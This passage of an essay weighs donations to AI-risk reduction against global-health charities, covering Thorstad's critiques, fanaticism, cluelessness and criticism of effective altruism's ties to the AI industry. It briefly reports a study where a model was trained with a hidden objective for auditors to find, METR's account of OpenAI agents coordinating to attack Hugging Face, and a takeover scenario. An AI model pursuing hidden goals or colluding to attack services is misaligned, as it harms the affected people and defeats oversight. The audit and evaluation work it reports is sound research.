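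| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to end soon and almost completely. Thorstad doubts this. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and get less from extra consumption. Thorstad answers that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, and that societies may not spend as sensibly as Aschenbrenner's model requires. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but a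 machine that had taken over Earth could easily take over a colony on Mars too.

He leaves out the argument that matters most here, that safe AI could itself end the danger. In a footnote he says it raises too many questions for one paper. Thorstad also leaves it out of an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), where he concludes only that arguments which do not appeal to AI are too weak.

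Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines the argument that an AI with the right goals could prevent engineered pandemics, block dangerous rival AIs and help people spread beyond Earth. David Bernard, who wrote the report, breaks this argument into 18 premises. For example, the AI must be able to handle every other existential risk, stay aligned indefinitely and never come under the control of bad actors. Preventing every disaster might also take more surveillance than people would accept. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%.

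Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, and they are probably too low. The premises aren't independent, since an AI that can stop a pandemic can probably also stop a rival AI. Two of the premises, that companies will be able to build AI that plans and acts and that they will have strong reasons to deploy it, also look nearly certain now. But even 0.56% is enough to matter, because multiplying it by the 160v in the table gives 0.9v, nine times what the same cut is worth if the danger never ends.

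A stable future might also be a bad one. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that choices with very long-lasting effects are likely to come soon. If a dictator's AI can hold power for millions of years, the future would be long and stable but terrible, and preventing that would be worth a great deal even if it saved no lives this century.

### Thorstad's other corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes longtermists for crediting us with lowering risk in centuries we can't control, for ignoring other risks and for assuming a huge future population. He reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models puts the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to humanity to 20% a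 century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. It rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000, if the program lowers risk only in this century. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per year of life saved.

The program was a general upgrade of health systems, so this is weak evidence about the price of work aimed directly at preventing extinction. But the point about other risks also applies to AI. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers AI risk by 1 in 100,000. If total risk is 20% in every century, that spending saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. It still saves more lives per dollar than bed nets, but 2.5 times as many instead of thousands of times as many.

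Thorstad cites Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that if women settle at an average of 1.66 children each, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, fewer than four for each person alive today. Nobody can forecast birth rates for centuries, and Thorstad notes that digital minds may multiply far more reliably than humans if people build them to value expansion. Still, for a donor who takes the projection seriously, counting future generations adds little to the case for prioritizing AI risk.

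Thorstad first worked on longtermism in 2020, as a postdoctoral researcher under Greaves at Oxford, and has since criticized it on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he was turning his papers into a book, *Beyond Longtermism*. He distrusts objections that claim to find one fatal flaw. He would rather combine many modest objections that most people can accept and then make a case for helping people in the short and medium term.

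### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you could either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Fanaticism is the view that no probability is too small to justify such a gamble if the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider the worry about fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

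Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask us to imagine a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the last, say by a tenth of a percent, but with a prize ten times as large. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 27,600 steps you have traded a certain benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far larger one. To avoid this, you must refuse some step however large the prize becomes, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

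Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject it may have to let their choice depend on distant events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may also have to make choices they know they would reject if they learned more.

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, though he accepts that this is somewhat awkward. The difficulty is choosing the threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which would rule out the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion buys on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Monton would set the threshold far lower.

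If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, the risk itself isn't tiny, but one donor's effect on it is. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 gift lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. But 100,000 such gifts add up to $1 billion, and if every donor treats her own effect as zero, nobody funds work that they would all agree is worthwhile together. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to reduce a risk of about one in a million. A funder with $1 billion to spend is dealing with larger probabilities than that, so the likelihood of failure is a weak excuse for doing nothing.

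The fanaticism comes from the estimated size of the future, because Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates depend on small chances that people will settle space or create digital minds. You can ignore those chances and still care about a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, but then you have to leave out most of the trillions of future lives that were supposed to make AI risk an easy choice over bed nets.

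### Not knowing which way the effects go

Saving a child from malaria has long-term effects. The child may have descendants, but parents may also choose to have fewer children when fewer die. A larger population may speed up economic growth or strain public services, and faster growth may bring better government or more dangerous technology. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes this uncertainty from ordinary unpredictability. A trip to the shops might change who gets born centuries from now, but we can ignore that effect because we have no reason to expect it to do more good than harm. When we save a child from malaria, we have serious reasons to expect more good than harm, serious reasons to expect the opposite, and no obvious way to weigh them.

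In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen draws the more radical conclusion that we may have no basis for ranking two options if our evidence supports a wide range of probabilities and the better option depends on which of them we use. He argues that this could apply even to choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

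AI safety work may also backfire. A technique for controlling AI may make it more useful, attracting investment and speeding up the race to build it. Slowing down a careful company may let a careless one take the lead. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to say that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and they doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes figures low enough for bed nets to do more good. Their example of figures that low is a future population of 10^14, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a reduction of 0.001% of that chance for $1 billion.

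Those numbers do look unreasonable, but the case for prioritizing AI can fail without them. With the 20% risk in every century assumed above, AI's lead is down to 2.5 times, and even a modest chance of backfiring would erase it. Thorstad adds that if people overlooked three important factors in these calculations, they have probably overlooked others.

A donor who cares about the far future can't dismiss AI work for its unknown effects and then judge bed nets only by the lives they save this year, because nets have unknown long-term effects too. Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), propose that people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. For nets, that leaves mostly the children who survive, and for AI work it includes the people alive today whom a catastrophe would kill, so the donor is back to comparing present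 lives.

### Comparing the causes under different assumptions

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduces a series of reports, known as CURVE, that test whether maximizing expected value really puts existential risk first. The researchers vary how far ahead they look and how much they dislike different kinds of risk. Their results cover existential risk in general:

| Assumption | Existential risk compared with global health |
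|---|---|
| Expected value, next few generations only | Probably no more than ten times better |
| Expected value, long future | Modest or astronomical, depending on the scenario |
| Extra weight on avoiding the worst outcomes | Looks better |
| Dislike of making no difference or doing harm | Looks worse |
| Dislike of uncertain probabilities | Looks worse |

So caution doesn't favor one cause over the other. Cautious people will fund work against extinction if they most want to avoid disaster, or buy nets if they most want their own money to achieve something. The second attitude is common but harder to defend in an altruist, since a child benefits just as much whoever saves her. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about uncertain probabilities. They argue that an altruist should worry about how uncertain the world's future is, and that funding safety work doesn't obviously make it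 more uncertain.

Another CURVE report gives less weight to estimates about the distant future because they are less reliable. A Bayesian combines new evidence with what she already believed, and gives noisy evidence less weight. If estimates get noisier the further ahead they reach, those about the year 3000 should hardly change her beliefs. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review, objects that her starting beliefs about the year 3000 should be more uncertain too. If both kinds of uncertainty grow at the same rate, she has no reason to give the later estimate less weight.

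The series also includes a cross-cause model, an online tool for comparing programs. Users enter a range of possible values for each input, and the tool returns a range of results. Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that the expected value of work on existential risk depends most on how long its effects last and how the future grows.

The ranking flips easily in Thorstad's simple model. With total risk at 20% per century, spending $1 billion on AI risk saves 500,000 lives if it prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, compared with 200,000 for nets. If it prevents only 0.1% of them, it saves 50,000, a quarter as many as nets. But if it prevents 0.1% and total risk is 1% per century, it saves a million, five times as many as nets.

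## What do critics say the turn to AI has cost, and has it made AI safer?

Many of the people who estimate how far money can reduce AI risk themselves work in or near the AI industry, and critics have suspected for over a decade that this affects their estimates.

### The charge of self-serving speculation

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, at Google's headquarters in California. He knew effective altruists mostly as people who took well-paid jobs to fund health charities, and he was alarmed that most conversations were about AI. He argued that the computer science majors had convinced each other that the world needed more computer science. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), he wrote in Vox that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position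 and interests" of its members, many of them white men in tech.

Matthews also objected to the arithmetic. Bostrom had estimated that 10^52 people might live in the future. If so, a $1,000 donation to MIRI is a bargain if it lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-17 and a waste if it lowers it by 10^-66, and Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which number was right. Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. He estimated the odds that a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb would all hit the same researcher, who had also won the lottery twice, during a tied election between Trump and Sanders. Those odds were about 10^-65, ten times higher than Matthews's lower figure.

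That deals with absurdly small probabilities but doesn't help much with realistic ones. Counting only people alive today, and assuming malaria nets save one life per $5,000, a $1,000 donation to AI safety would save as many lives on average as the same donation to nets if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 41 billion. Nobody can tell by intuition whether the reduction is 1 in 4 billion or 1 in 400 billion, and the choice of cause depends on which it is.

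The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a related argument that year in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of a book by MacAskill. She granted that effective altruists' methods work for controlled programs such as deworming, but argued that for messier problems the numbers become guesses, and people can choose guesses that support the conclusions they already wanted. She found it unsurprising that the movement was popular in Silicon Valley: "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?"

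She also complained that MacAskill ignored the causes of poverty, such as debt, trade and the exploitation of labor. *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (Crary, 2026) similarly criticizes effective altruists for relying on the assumptions of standard economics. But this objection applies to malaria nets at least as much as to AI safety, so it can't help a donor choose between them.

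Eleven years after the conference, Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting to it. He now trusts the people who were worried in 2015 much more, partly because some of them made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Matthews now works at Coefficient Giving, which could bias him, but anyone can check the progress he describes.

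That progress refutes the idea that AI risk was a fantasy about technology that would never exist. It also makes Srinivasan's suspicion less relevant to forecasts of AI's future abilities, since people with no stake in the answer can see how fast AI is improving. Her suspicion still applies to claims about how much safety work achieves, because there is no comparable public record to check them against.

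Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes the harsher charge that the movement attracted people with charities for the global poor and then turned to AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism had answered a milder version in 2015. Its reply to Matthews, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, said that the movement had always been about using evidence to challenge received wisdom. That is a fair defense of changing priorities, as long as the movement tells newcomers what its priorities are now. The turn to AI has also hurt the movement itself. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on its forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

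### Peter Singer's position

Peter Singer, whose drowning child argument inspired the movement, takes the risk of extinction seriously but does not want preventing it to come before everything else. In 2013 he co-wrote an essay in favor of doing more to prevent extinction. Two years later he said he could understand working on asteroids, because people could plausibly reduce the danger by finding those on a collision path and deflecting them. He found some other risks harder to judge.

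In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that helps our species survive and spread beyond Earth. He concludes that we should prefer ways of reducing the risk of extinction that also help people now and in the near future. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else.

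That last claim is hard to believe about AI. If dangerous systems arrive within ten years, sending more children to school now will hardly affect how companies build them. His warning is also about longtermism, and a donor who worries that AI could kill people alive today isn't treating their problems as insignificant. It is more useful to ask, as he did about asteroids, whether there is a believable way to reduce the risk.

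### Who gets to define the risk?

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk had developed around a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and the hope of transforming humanity through technology. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, a future in which people live happily but give up on advanced technology may count as one. Most people have never agreed to that definition. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from this vision of the future, and to give more people a say in which risks to take.

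When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, for fear that funders would punish them or their institutions. Other effective altruists had encouraged them, and the following year the movement held a contest for criticism of itself, with $100,000 in prizes. But the worry remains if researchers still depend on a few funders for their salaries. If grantees can lose their funding for disagreeing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That is a reason to trust the field's risk estimates less, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. The disputed definition also matters little to anyone who counts only present lives, since everyone dying is a catastrophe by any definition.

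Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. In a 2024 paper, they group effective altruism and longtermism with five other movements, including transhumanism and rationalism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build AGI and that the movements' ideals descend from 20th-century eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers normally test a product against a list of intended uses and such a system has none. They want companies to build narrow systems instead.

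Even if every detail of the historical claim is true, AI could still be dangerous, because a belief with an ugly history can be correct. The historical claim is better evidence of what some people in the field want from AI. The technical claim supports worrying about advanced AI, although Gebru and Torres are mostly concerned with harms such as exploited workers and biased systems, not extinction. So they disagree with effective altruists partly about the remedy. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, had already accused the movement of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

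Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) share much of this criticism, though they take both present and long-term risks seriously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that debates about superintelligence distract from holding people accountable for AI.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried was once the movement's most famous donor. Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012 and that MacAskill became his moral adviser. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2022 its charitable fund began giving large sums to longtermist projects. FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Time magazine reported that people had warned the movement's leaders about his conduct years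 before.

The leaders had trusted a donor they should have checked. Bankman-Fried had also said in an interview that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, which might have worried people who work to prevent human extinction. But he could have committed the same fraud to fund malaria nets. The scandal bears on the choice of cause mainly because AI work requires more trust. A donor can check whether nets reached a village, but she must rely on experts to judge how much a research grant reduces the risk of extinction.

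A year after FTX failed, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The directors explained little about their decision, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. An outside law firm later found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they worried about product safety.

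*Effective altruism movement*, a collection of excerpts from Alexander's posts, includes his complaint that people now thought all effective altruists had ever done was endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the OpenAI affair. OpenAI's directors may have been right about Altman, but they failed to anticipate how staff and investors would respond, and they lost their influence over the company. That counts against putting safety-minded people on the boards of AI companies as a way to reduce AI risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

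### What has the spending achieved?

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when hardly any other philanthropists did. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students with ties to Stanford who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains about 100 people at a time. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

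Matthews points to Chris Olah and Buck Shlegeris, whom he met in 2015. Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a model. Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which developed the field of AI control, the search for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave. In a comment on the forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one defender also credits the movement with strengthening government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR.

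This shows that the money created a field. A skeptic in the same comments asked whether the field had made anyone safer, and noted that companies have their own reasons to want reliable products they can understand. Someone replied with an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The skeptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. That seems fair, because the tools can find a problem that researchers planted, but one that arose by itself in a more capable model may be much harder to find.

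Outside evaluation probably provides the strongest evidence that this work has made a difference. A company will pay for reliability because its customers want it, but it gains much less from letting outsiders publish its failures. METR's investigation in August gave the public a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated to attack Hugging Face. Without a community already working on such evaluations, perhaps nobody could have done it so quickly. Even so, nobody has shown that this work has prevented a catastrophe. One defender replied that AI has not yet been able to cause one, so there has been none to prevent. That reasonably explains the missing evidence, but donors still have to decide without that evidence.

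### Did it speed AI up?

The argument that the movement made things worse begins with its funding of OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the research the money paid for. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received in donations. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano.

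Christiano and Dario Amodei also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and Amodei meant RLHF to make AI do what people want, and it also proved very effective for making AI that people would pay for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

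henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to Matthews, calls RLHF essential for building the very thing effective altruists feared. He says the same of scaling laws, which let companies predict how much better a larger model will be before they pay to train it. He cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer for one language model, although many researchers there doubted that it would work and some wanted to grow more gradually.

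Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Many early employees came from effective altruism. The first investors included Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype who funds work on existential risk. Anthropic describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

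Some of this would surely have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence of predictable scaling in 2017, before OpenAI's better-known paper. Christiano has argued that RLHF was a simple enough idea that others would soon have used it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, far more than the $30 million, although OpenAI might have attracted less without its early work. But henryaj points out that nobody else was obviously eager to spend millions on training language models, though he admits that we can't know what would have happened.

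The movement may well have brought powerful AI forward by months or a few years, and nobody knows whether its safety work has made up for that. Someone who agrees with Barnett that delaying AI would lead to more deaths would count the acceleration as a benefit. For everyone else, this history is a good reason to consider seriously whether a new grant could backfire. New grants can still be worthwhile, since refusing to fund an evaluation in 2027 wouldn't undo the founding of Anthropic. Donors can favor work that wouldn't mainly help companies build better products.

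### Money from AI companies

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and closed its first day worth about $1.76 trillion. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A commenter on the forum copy of Matthews's essay put that pledge at about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had disbursed in its history. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, forecasts well over $100 billion for philanthropy if OpenAI also goes public.

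*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critic's post on the movement's own forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares would lose money if she funded a successful campaign to stop frontier training. Even an honest donor in that position might find research that makes Claude more reliable a little more appealing. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that humanists should lead the opposition instead, because effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the world.

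The personal ties are close too. Karnofsky, who persuaded Open Philanthropy to take AI seriously, is now married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works at the company. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote one of the best-known estimates of AI risk, left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character. He publicly discussed his reasons, including his views on safety-focused people working at AI companies, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Donors could reduce theirs by selling their shares early and giving the money to funds they don't control.

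Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety money mostly pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the movement. It counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million to global health. The health figure is probably too low, because it comes from a database covering about $840 million of grants, while Coefficient Giving says it directed over $1 billion that year. Moore's estimate implies about $350 million for health.

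Jacobin also claims that AI safety is no longer neglected, since investors value Anthropic at over $1 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from selling AI, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making it safe. The complaint about insularity is harder to dismiss. Every research field pays its own researchers, but someone can check a health charity's work by counting the children who got medicine. AI safety has no equivalent check, so its funders should be more suspicious of grants to their friends.

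The same wealth could also do a great deal for poor people. Many early Anthropic employees pledged to give to charity before they worked on AI. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving has set up separate funds for global health, AI safety and animal welfare that outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving has already raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, mainly because it expects such gifts. If a tenth of a $37.8 billion pledge went to global health, that would be nearly four times the $1 billion budget.

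### The political attacks of 2026

By September 2026, several officials in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described groups with ties to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. The administration fears that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market, so it has a motive to discredit people who warn about AI.

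Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* makes a more philosophical version of the conservative case, objecting that effective altruists treat a preference for the people close to you as a defect. This objection applies to Singer's original argument, and anyone who shares that objection should also object to sending malaria nets abroad.

People in the movement mostly reply that it is broader than its critics think. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits it with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell and says those who think AI will probably kill everyone are a loud minority. She also sees AI safety becoming a separate movement, in which case health charities may suffer for a reputation they did little to create. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson says global health has received much more money than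 AI for many years. In 2025, that was true of the movement as a whole but not of its largest funder.

The attacks don't seem to have made Americans less afraid of AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.
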